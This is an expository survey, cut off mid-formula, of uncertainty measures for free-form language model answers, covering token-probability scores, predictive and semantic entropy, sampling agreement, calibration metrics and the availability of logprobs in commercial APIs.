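# Entropy, sampling and self-reported confidence as measures of uncertainty in free-form language model output

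## What an uncertainty score is for and how it is judged

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. An uncertainty score is a number meant to help tell them apart. A person may use it to decide which answers to check, and a program may use it to withhold an answer or to run a search first. The score is hardest to build for free-form generation, where the output can be anything from a short phrase to many pages and there is no fixed list of possible answers.

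Recent models still guess when they do not know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how readily they do this on factual questions across a broad range of topics, and calls the result a "hallucination rate". In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra.

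Artificial Analysis calculates the rate by dividing the number of incorrect answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*). GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is therefore a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, not of all the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, which makes about five wrong answers per hundred questions. The rate can also change sharply from one model to the next. On an earlier set of questions, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Still, when a model with a 59% rate lacks the answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not, and its wording may not show that it is guessing.

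### How a model writes an answer

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software around the model picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

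A token probability is therefore always conditional: it is the probability of the next word-piece, given everything before it. Multiplying these figures gives the probability of a whole answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, write it as

$$p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)=\prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where *x* is the prompt, **s** the answer, *s<sub>i</sub>* its *i*-th token and *s<sub><i</sub>* the tokens before that one. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.684.

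How the software picks each token is a separate choice. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding), or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. A sampled model may give two different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software divides every logit *z* by the temperature *T* before it applies the softmax:

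$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 they become roughly 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and at *T* = 2 roughly 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. As *T* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The draws follow the model's own probabilities only at *T* = 1, so counting answers sampled at another temperature measures a sharpened or flattened version of those probabilities.

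### Why a class probability does not carry over

Uncertainty is comparatively simple to measure for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. The classifier gives each label a probability, and one minus the highest probability is a usable score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this doesn't work for generated text. The possible answers are practically unbounded, and the model produces a new distribution at every token rather than one for the whole input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences of ten tokens, too many to list with their probabilities.

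There is a further difference, and it matters more. Labels exclude one another: an image in class 17 is not also in class 29. Sentences do not. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" and two invented distributions. In the first, the model gives "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. In the second it gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The usual measure of spread is entropy,

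$$H=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Taken over the model's whole output sequences for one prompt, it goes by the name of predictive entropy. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.94, although the first model is torn between two cities and the second has nearly settled on one. Adding up the probabilities of answers that mean the same leaves 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London in the second case, and the entropy drops to 0.33. In the first case nothing merges and it stays at 0.94.

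Even the merged figure of 0.9 is only the chance that the model will write something meaning "Paris", not the chance that the answer is true. A misconception can also have a high probability if the training text repeats it often enough. Whether more probable answers are more often correct has to be tested for each model and task.

### Three families of score

Most of the scores in use fall into three families, which differ in what they read and what they cost.

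| Family | What it reads | Model calls | Token probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability scores | The probabilities of the tokens in an answer | One; several to estimate predictive entropy | Yes |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to one prompt, and a judgement of which mean the same | One per sample, plus the comparisons | No, if the score only counts answers |
| Self-reported confidence | The model's response to a question about its own answer | One or two | For P(True), yes; for a confidence written as text, no |

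The last column often determines which measure can be used, because some providers sell access to a model's text but not to its probabilities. GPT-4 did not expose output probabilities when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did the work reported in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They therefore computed a version of semantic entropy, which is entropy over meanings as in the Paris example, from counts of sampled answers alone. For most of their question-answering tests they drew ten answers per question. They compared semantic entropy with a self-report measure called P(True), the probability a model gives to the token "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Their version of P(True) also showed the model some "brainstormed" alternatives, which adds to the one or two calls in the table. Kang and colleagues also list probing a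 model's internal states, which requires access to those states.

The families also differ in what they score. Kang and colleagues separate scores for a question-and-answer pair from scores for the question alone. The probability of a particular answer is a pair-level score, while predictive entropy is a question-level score. High entropy indicates that answers to the prompt vary, but it does not identify the bad ones. A system that has already shown the user an answer usually needs a pair-level score.

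Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, note that some works use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. They define confidence as how sure the model is that its output is correct, and uncertainty as how much that confidence fluctuates over many trials. For judging a score, the two differ mostly in sign, since reversing the order of an uncertainty score gives a confidence score.

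### Calibration and ranking

A score can be judged on two largely separate qualities, calibration and ranking. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed share of correct answers, so that about 80% of the answers given 0.8 are right. It ranks well if it places correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever its scale.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, say ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

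$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both, and the Brier score responds to ranking as well as to calibration.

The most common measure of ranking alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, so it misordered roughly one in five pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

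The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is closer to how people use a score. The evaluator drops the most uncertain answer, notes the accuracy of the rest, drops the next, and so on. Averaging the accuracies along the way gives a figure *A*, which the evaluator then compares with the same figure for dropping answers at random and for dropping all the wrong ones first:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_\text{score}-A_\text{random}}{A_\text{perfect}-A_\text{random}}$$

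Random order gives 0 and perfect order gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues report a related measure, the plain area under the curve of accuracy against rejections. This area is easy to interpret for one model but hard to compare across models, because a model that is right 95% of the time has a large area whichever uncertainty score is used.

An example with ten answers, seven of them right, shows how far the measures can diverge. One method gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. A second gives each right answer 0.99 and each wrong answer 0.98. A third does the same as the second, except that it gives one of the wrong answers 1.00.

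| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong | 0.287 | 0.288 | 1 | 1 |
| Same, but one wrong answer at 1.00 | 0.289 | 0.292 | 0.67 | −0.10 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. The second score finds every error, but its average confidence is 0.987 while the accuracy is 0.7, which gives an ECE of 0.287 if both of its values fall into one bin. Bins narrow enough to separate 0.98 from 0.99 give an ECE of 0.301, so ECE depends partly on how the evaluator draws the bins. The constant score also has the better Brier score.

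The first failure is more serious. Anyone with a set of answers already marked right or wrong can repair the second score by mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0. No mapping can repair the first score, because it gives right and wrong answers the same number.

In the third row, changing one number by 0.02 barely affects ECE but makes the ranking much worse. AUROC falls to 0.67, because only 14 of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are still in the correct order. PRR falls below zero, because the confident error is the last answer to be rejected and lowers the accuracy of the small sets left near the end. If the evaluator stops after rejecting half the answers, PRR for the same score is 0.56, so a published PRR is hard to interpret without knowing where the curve stopped.

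Which property matters depends on how the score is used. Sending the most uncertain tenth of a batch to a human reviewer requires only good ranking. Showing a user "80% likely to be correct", or weighing the chance of an error against the harm it would cause, also requires calibration. Entropy is not a probability, so ECE does not apply to it until someone fits a mapping from entropy to the chance of being correct.

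### Missing knowledge, ambiguity and confabulation

A model's answers can vary even when it isn't missing any knowledge. If a user asks who won the final in 2012, a model with access to every sports result could still give different answers, because the user didn't specify which final. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data or the question, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model lacks. The model should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, but if it lacks the knowledge to answer, it should search or refuse.

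In theory, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated. Kang and colleagues give the standard decomposition, which is defined over many versions of the model, each consistent with the training data. Total entropy is the average entropy within each version (aleatoric) plus a term for how far the versions disagree (epistemic). With two versions and two possible answers, the total is 0.69 both when each version is split evenly between the answers and when each is certain but they favour different answers. The uncertainty is all aleatoric in the first case and all epistemic in the second. Telling these cases apart takes several models, and Kuhn and colleagues, who worked with samples from a single model, considered training additional ones often prohibitively expensive.

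A score from one model therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Abbasli and colleagues found that in practice the methods separate the two only partially, and they treat the distinction as approximate. The reviews also differ on which kind leads to hallucination. Kang and colleagues tie it closely to epistemic uncertainty, while Abbasli and colleagues cite work that traces it to aleatoric uncertainty. Scores that only partially separate the two can hardly settle the question.

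Errors also differ in whether they recur when the question is asked again. Farquhar and colleagues use the word confabulation for an answer that is wrong and also arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not, under identical instructions. They distinguish confabulations from consistent errors, such as a misconception learned from bad training data or a systematic failure of reasoning. Resampling exposes a confabulation because the answers vary, but a consistent error recurs each time, so a score based on disagreement rates it as certain.

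"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" counted every wrong answer as an error, including those the model gave consistently, which semantic entropy is not designed to detect. The paper therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. Semantic entropy also did better than a classifier trained on the model's internal states, which can learn to spot other kinds of error, and the paper infers from this that confabulations make up a large part of the mistakes models make. This evidence is indirect and comes from LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the share may well be different in the models of 2026.

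## Scoring an answer from its token probabilities

A model computes a probability for every possible token before it writes one, so scoring an answer from those probabilities takes almost no extra computation. Five such scores recur in the literature, often under several names each, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose someone asks a model when a bridge opened, and the model can give only four answers. It begins with "In" (probability 0.6) or "During" (0.4), then writes "1932" or "1933" and stops. The probabilities of "1932" and "1933" are 0.7 and 0.3 after "In", and 0.9 and 0.1 after "During". The answer to score is "In 1932".

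In the table, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the answer's *i*-th token given everything before it, and *L* is the number of tokens. *H<sub>i</sub>* is the entropy of the whole next-token distribution at position *i*, including the tokens the model did not pick.

| Score | Formula | Value for "In 1932" |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | $\sum_i \ln p_i$ | −0.87 |
| Length-normalised log-probability | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \ln p_i$ | −0.43 |
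| Perplexity | $\exp\bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \ln p_i\bigr)$ | 1.54 |
| Mean token entropy | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_i H_i$ | 0.64 |
| Predictive entropy | $-\sum_{\mathbf{s}} p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)\ln p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)$ | 1.17 |

The sequence log-probability is the logarithm of the answer's probability, here ln 0.42. With the sign reversed, it is called the negative log-likelihood. Perplexity rescales the length-normalised log-probability, so the two always rank answers identically. A perplexity of 1.54 means that the model was about as unsure at each step as if it were choosing among 1.54 equally likely tokens. Unlike these measures, mean token entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If a token has probability 0.5, the other 0.5 may be mostly on one alternative or spread thinly over a thousand.

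The first four scores need only one answer. Predictive entropy measures uncertainty over the question as a whole, so in the example it is calculated from all four possible answers, whose probabilities are 0.42, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.04.

### What can be computed, and what can't

A real model has too many possible answers to list (10<sup>100</sup> for 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000), and each would need its own run through the model. Malinin and Gales (2020) describe this problem for machine translation and speech recognition in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. The sum can't feasibly be computed exactly, but there are two ways to estimate it by sampling.

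The direct way to estimate the entropy is to draw some answers and average their negative log-probabilities. In the bridge example, each draw gives 0.87, 1.71, 1.02 or 3.22, depending on the answer. Kuhn and colleagues point out that improbable sentences dominate this average. "During 1933" comes up about once in 25 draws, but when it does, it contributes 3.22, almost three times the true entropy.

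The other way uses the chain rule for entropy:

$$H=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{s}}\Bigl[\sum_i H_i(\mathbf{s}_{<i})\Bigr]$$

The negative log-probability of an answer is a sum with one term per token. Once the earlier tokens are fixed, the expected value of the next term is, by definition, the entropy of the next-token distribution, so replacing each term with that entropy leaves the expected total unchanged. Any answer that starts with "In" now gives 0.67 + 0.61 = 1.28, and any answer that starts with "During" gives 0.67 + 0.33 = 1.00. Their average, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, is 1.17, the exact predictive entropy. The estimate is unbiased even with a single sample, and the standard deviation of one draw here is 0.14, compared with 0.52 for the direct method.

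This holds only if the draws come from the model's own distribution, at temperature 1 and with no rule that discards unlikely tokens. The entropies must also cover the full vocabulary, and the program must sum them along each answer before averaging over answers. Malinin and Gales divide each total by the answer's length, giving an entropy per token, so that they can compare long answers with short ones. They also replace random draws with beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial sentences at each step, and weight the results by probability. This takes no more computation than ordinary decoding, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

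No comparable shortcut exists for meanings. The probability that a model expresses the meaning *c* is a sum over all its wordings:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{\mathbf{s}\in c}p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)$$

In the example, "In 1932" and "During 1932" have a combined probability of 0.78. A real model could also write "It opened in 1932", "1932, I believe" and too many other versions to list. The chain rule can't give the total probability of a meaning, because the model produces a distribution over next tokens, not over meanings. Adding up the probabilities of the wordings that appear in a sample gives only a lower limit on that total. Grouping sampled answers by meaning can estimate it, but this requires generating more answers and testing whether they mean the same thing.

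### Log-probability against entropy

Although entropy takes in more of the distribution than log-probability, it was worse at finding errors in Malinin and Gales' tests. They trained ensembles of ten translation models and six speech models, computed both kinds of score for each output, and measured how well the scores singled out poor sentences. Log-probability reached a PRR of 0.458 on English-to-German translation and 0.390 on English-to-French, compared with 0.281 and 0.259 for chain-rule entropy. The gap was smaller for speech, at 0.659 against 0.612 on clean recordings.

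Their explanation is that entropy also counts tokens the system never wrote. Entropy measures the chance of an error at a position, while log-probability concerns the particular token written there. A sentence usually has many good translations but only one correct transcript, so the unwritten tokens add more irrelevant spread to the entropy in translation than in transcription.

An output with a high log-probability can still be badly wrong. When Malinin and Gales gave the English-to-German system French sentences, it often copied the words into its output with high confidence. Log-probability had an AUROC of 0.19 for distinguishing these inputs from ordinary English, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the system usually assigned higher log-probabilities to its outputs for the French sentences. A measure of disagreement among the ten models reached 0.71, but it requires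 all ten models.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, found a similar order on short factual questions. They tested five open models, from Gemma-2B to Falcon-40B, on three question sets. The log-probability of the most likely answer had an average AUROC of 0.715 across the 15 combinations, compared with 0.646 for its length-normalised version and 0.600 for predictive entropy.

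The entropy figure probably understates how well entropy can perform. Nguyen and colleagues computed it by summing −*p* ln *p* over ten generated answers, ignoring all other possible answers. Ten answers with a probability of 0.001 each add up to only 0.07, while a single answer with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.09. A model that spreads its probability over thousands of answers can therefore appear more certain than one that puts most of its probability on a single answer. Neither of the sampling estimators described above has this defect.

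### The effect of length

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each below one, so it falls with every added token. A 500-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.99 has a total probability of 0.0066. A five-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total of 0.031, almost five times as high, although the model was far less sure of each token. Dividing the log-probability by the length ranks the longer answer higher, because its per-token probability is 0.99 rather than 0.5.

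Kuhn and colleagues interpret dividing by length as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. That is sometimes about right, but it can fail when longer answers really are more often wrong. Their example is TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short reference answers, where an evaluator who demands a close match will tend to reject a long reply. Length is then evidence about correctness, and normalising discards it.

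A comparison by Nguyen and colleagues fits this account. They marked an answer correct if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, exceeded a cut-off. For Gemma-7B on science questions, the length-normalised score did slightly better than the plain one at a cut-off of 0.3 (0.765 against 0.755) and slightly worse at 0.4 (0.784 against 0.792). Extra words lower the overlap, so more long answers probably count as incorrect at the higher cut-off, and the plain score already rates long answers lower. The differences are small, but which score works better can depend on how the evaluator defines a correct answer, even for the same model and questions.

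Averaging also dilutes local errors. If one token in the same 500-token answer, a date, has a probability of only 0.05, the geometric mean of the token probabilities falls from 0.990 to 0.984. Readers are unlikely to notice from such a small drop that the date may be wrong.

### Tokens that carry the answer

The same problem affects short answers. Suppose every token in a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.85 because the answer could be worded in many ways. In another 20-token answer, 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token for the year has 0.05. The geometric means are 0.850 and 0.853, so loose wording and a guessed fact get nearly the same score.

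One repair gives the tokens unequal weights:

$$U=-\sum_i w_i\ln p_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Equal weights of 1/*L* give the length-normalised score. If the year gets half the total weight and the other 19 tokens share the rest, the second answer's average falls to 0.22, while the first answer's average stays at 0.85 for any choice of weights.

Finding the weights automatically is difficult. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that attempt it. SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") uses an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, to rate how much each token matters to the meaning. A variant applies the same idea to whole sentences. MARS ("meaning-aware response scoring") fine-tunes a small text-reading model to do the rating. Any such method adds a second model whose mistakes affect the score, and Nguyen and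 colleagues call the results of this family moderate in practice. Weighting also can't help when the decisive token is wrong but has a high probability.

Claim-conditioned probability changes the probabilities themselves. At each position, an entailment model compares the chosen token with its most probable alternatives. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, give the token's score as

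$$\frac{P(\text{entailing})}{P(\text{entailing})+P(\text{contradicting})}$$

where each *P* is the total probability of the tokens in that group. Alternatives that neither preserve nor contradict the meaning drop out. For "In 1932", the alternative "During" preserves the meaning, so the first position scores 1. "1933" contradicts it, so the second scores 0.7. The product is 0.70, much closer than the raw 0.42 to the 0.78 that the model gives to 1932 in all wordings. It falls short because the method looks at alternatives one position at a time. It never follows "During" to the next step, where 1932 had a probability of 0.9.

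Because the score is a product, it again depends on the answer's length. In Müller and colleagues' tests on long answers, the scores fell towards zero as the text grew and showed no meaningful relation to correctness. A single error by the entailment model could shift the product, and so could words such as "the" that carry no claim. Scoring single claims partly avoids these problems, since a claim covers only a few tokens.

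### Using the few most probable answers

PRO, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, stays with probabilities and drops the comparison of meanings. It generates ten answers and keeps the *K* most probable, with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> ≥ … ≥ *p<sub>K</sub>*. The score is

$$\text{PRO}=-\ln p_K-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

This is a lower bound on predictive entropy. The top *K* answers contribute their exact terms. Every other answer has a probability of at most *p<sub>K</sub>*, so its negative logarithm is at least −ln *p<sub>K</sub>*. Replacing each of these logarithms with −ln *p<sub>K</sub>* cannot raise the total, and collecting the terms gives the formula. The bound holds only if the search has found the *K* most probable answers. In the bridge example, the bound is 0.87 with one answer, 0.96 with two, 1.11 with three and 1.17, the exact entropy, with all four.

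Including more answers tightens the bound but does not always improve error detection. On TriviaQA, Gemma-2B's AUROC was highest with a single answer (0.806) and fell to 0.778 with six, while Llama2-13B's rose from 0.684 with one to 0.809 with eight. PRO therefore lets *K* vary by question, keeping only answers with a probability above a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the threshold on 100 labelled examples for each pair of model and question set, and the best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. Two answers cannot both have a probability above 0.5, so a threshold above 0.5 leaves at most one answer and reduces PRO to plain log-probability. This happened with both Falcon models on two of the three question sets.

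PRO averaged 0.739, against 0.715 for plain log-probability. About two thirds of the gain came from Llama2-13B on two question sets, and plain log-probability, unlike PRO, was not tuned on labelled examples. PRO also requires generating ten answers, so the only work it saves over methods that compare meanings is the comparisons.

In the same experiment, semantic entropy averages only 0.618, compared with the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported on their own tasks. Nguyen and colleagues computed it from answers produced by a beam search that favours variety. Such answers do not occur in proportion to the model's probabilities, which may have lowered the score. Liang and colleagues also found evidence that the meanings of answers are useful. They trained small classifiers to predict correctness from the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added information from the token probabilities.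 Across three models on TriviaQA, this raised AUROC from 0.871–0.884 to 0.884–0.894, so most of the usable signal was already in the samples. Existing scores such as mean token entropy did no better than the classifier trained on the same level of information, so simple formulas may leave some of that signal unused.

### What later training does to the probabilities

All these scores depend on the model spreading out its probabilities when it is unsure, and training after the initial stage can undo that. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions, and many later train it to write out its reasoning before it answers.

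Müller and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of open-weight models from several developers. They used four multiple-choice question sets, ranging from general knowledge to graduate-level science. They asked for a single letter as the answer and used the probability of that letter as the confidence. They tried four prompts, kept the one that put the most probability on valid letters, and restricted the output to those letters.

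Instruction tuning concentrated nearly all the probability on one option in most model families, with a few exceptions among Mistral's models. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation and distinguish it from overconfidence, in which confidence exceeds accuracy. A polarised model that is always right isn't overconfident, but if it is sometimes wrong, it assigns almost the same probability to its errors as to its correct answers.

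The reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were also polarised. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were less polarised and better calibrated, and their reasoning seemed to go through several options before settling on one. Size and architecture did not explain the difference, so Müller and colleagues suspect it comes from training, but the developers have not disclosed enough detail about their training to check this.

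Some polarisation is expected because a reasoning model's probability for the answer letter is conditional on the reasoning it has already written. Suppose half of a model's possible lines of reasoning end in "so the answer is A" and half in "so the answer is B". Whichever one it writes, the final letter may have a probability of 0.99, although the chance of getting A from a fresh start is one in two. The letter's probability leaves out the uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model will write. Calculating that uncertainty exactly would require a sum over every possible line of reasoning, which is as intractable as the sum over wordings.

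Calibration error also rose with the difficulty of the reasoning, but this could happen even if the confidence scores were equally uninformative on easy and hard questions. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, its ECE is the gap between 0.99 and its accuracy, which is 0.04 at 95% accuracy and 0.59 at 40%. Müller and colleagues make the same point about ECE in general and recommend plotting confidence against accuracy alongside it.

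### Which commercial models return token probabilities

Many developers can no longer compute these scores for the strongest commercial models. APIs usually call token probabilities "logprobs". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove logprobs settings from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none" as an option. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they can still return token probabilities when they answer without reasoning. Scores from those answers may be a poor measure of the model's uncertainty when it does reason.

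Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this route ignores requests for logprobs and always returns that field empty.

Error detection that relies on token probabilities can stop working if a provider withdraws them, as Google has done for its newer Gemini models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests that had worked the day before now failed. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* (J_Kvt) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs, while the older 2.5 Flash still did. The reply on Google's developer forum said that this is intended and that the 3.X models no longer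 return them.

Even where the feature works, it may return too little. OpenAI's interface gives at most the 20 most likely tokens per position. That is enough for log-probability and perplexity, which need only the chosen token, but entropy needs the whole distribution. The argument behind PRO supplies a lower bound here as well: if the 20 listed tokens leave a probability *r* unaccounted for, the entropy at that position is at least

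$$-\sum_{k=1}^{20}p_k\ln p_k-r\ln p_{20}$$

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the full distribution at every step and needs no such bound.

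## Sampling several answers and measuring how far they disagree

If a provider doesn't return token probabilities, a developer can still send the model the same prompt several times and compare the answers. A model that has learned when a bridge opened should give the same year each time, even if the wording varies, while a model that is guessing should give different years. Semantic entropy is the best-known score built on this idea. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it a year later.

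### How semantic entropy works

The program samples *M* answers to the prompt, often ten. It groups answers that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities within each group, and computes the entropy of the totals.

Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, as "It opened in 1932" and "1932 was the year it opened" do. "It opened in March 1932" entails "It opened in 1932", but not the reverse, so those two go into separate groups. An entailment model labels each ordered pair of answers as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Its input includes the question as well as the answers, because an answer like "Paris" is not a statement and entails nothing by itself.

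The program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Grouping ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45, one for every pair, if they all differ. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, an entailment model so much smaller than the model under test that a comparison took less time than generating a single token, so nearly all the computing time goes into sampling. They labelled 300 generations by hand to check the grouping, and found that the entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage.

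The last step is the usual entropy formula, applied to meanings *c* instead of wordings:

$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\ln p(c\mid x)$$

This calculation lowered the entropy in the Paris example from 0.94 to 0.33. In the bridge example, it gives 1932 a probability of 0.78 and 1933 a probability of 0.22, and lowers the entropy from 1.17 to 0.53.

### Three estimators under one name

The formula needs the total probability of every meaning, but the program has only a sample. The two papers fill that gap differently. The 2023 paper averages over the groups *C<sub>i</sub>* that turn up in the sample, where |*C*| is the number of groups:

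$$-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\ln p(C_i\mid x)$$

The 2024 paper rescales the group probabilities so that they add up to one, then weights each group by its share:

$$-\sum_i P(C_i)\ln P(C_i),\qquad P(C_i)=\frac{p(C_i\mid x)}{\sum_j p(C_j\mid x)}$$

The 2023 formula gives rare meanings too much weight because it averages over groups, counting each meaning once. Kuhn and colleagues call it unbiased, which would be true if it averaged over the sampled answers, where common meanings come up more often than rare ones. If the sample contains all four wordings from the bridge example, the 2023 formula gives (0.25 + 1.51)/2 = 0.88 and the 2024 formula gives the correct 0.53.

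But when all the samples fall into one group, the rescaling makes that group's share 1 and the 2024 score zero, no matter how improbable the answers were. The 2023 formula keeps some of the information in the plain log-probability, so a sample that contained only "In 1932" would still score −ln 0.42 = 0.87.

Farquhar and colleagues needed to rescale because they also divide each log-probability by the answer's length. This turns the 0.42 of "In 1932" into its square root, 0.65, and the 0.36 of "During 1932" into 0.60. Together these add up to 1.25, but a probability cannot exceed 1. After rescaling, the shares are 0.67 and 0.33, but the entropy is now 0.64 because taking square roots made the probabilities more even.

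The discrete version avoids all of this by counting. If *n<sub>i</sub>* of the *M* samples fall into group *i*, then

$$P(C_i)=\frac{n_i}{M}$$

Eight answers of 1932 and two of 1933 give an entropy of 0.50. This discrete version needs no token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the version that uses them. But it is coarse, because ten samples allow at most 42 different scores, from 0 to ln 10 = 2.30. Every question on which all ten answers agree scores exactly zero, so no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones among these questions.

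### Scoring the answer that the user sees

Semantic entropy scores a question rather than a particular answer. Farquhar and colleagues computed it from ten sampled answers, then drew another answer at a low temperature and judged whether that one was correct. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues against this set-up because the answer and its uncertainty come from two different distributions, and tests judging the most probable meaning instead. The mismatch matters if, for example, the separate answer is "1933" but eight of the ten samples give 1932. The entropy is then a fairly low 0.50, although most of the samples contradict the answer the user sees.

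Answer frequency, the share of samples that agree with the answer being scored, handles this case. It gives "1932" a confidence of 0.8 and "1933" a confidence of 0.2. It ignores how the other samples divide, so the score is the same whether two disagreeing samples name the same year or different years. Unlike entropy, it already lies between 0 and 1, so an evaluator can measure its ECE directly.

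SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) does something similar for the sentences of a longer response. It samples several other responses and checks each sentence of the original response against every sample. *BEACON* (2026) lists three ways to compare them: the probability of contradiction according to an entailment model, a similarity measure called BERTScore, and the overlap of single words. The sentence's score is the average over the samples. In the contradiction version, a sample that doesn't mention the matter does not count against the sentence, whereas semantic entropy's two-way test treats the omission as a different meaning.

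### Partial agreement

Sorting answers into groups treats any two answers as either the same or different, with nothing in between. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "1 October 1998", and its further samples gave either that date or just the year. The date entails the year but not the other way round, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged an answer that was probably right.

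Graph measures keep the degrees of similarity. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, credit Lin and colleagues with this approach, which treats each sampled answer as a point in a network and gives each pair a similarity *W<sub>ij</sub>* between 0 and 1. Let *D<sub>i</sub>* be the sum of answer *i*'s similarities to all *M* answers, itself included. The degree score, often written Deg, is

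$$U_\text{Deg}=1-\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i D_i$$

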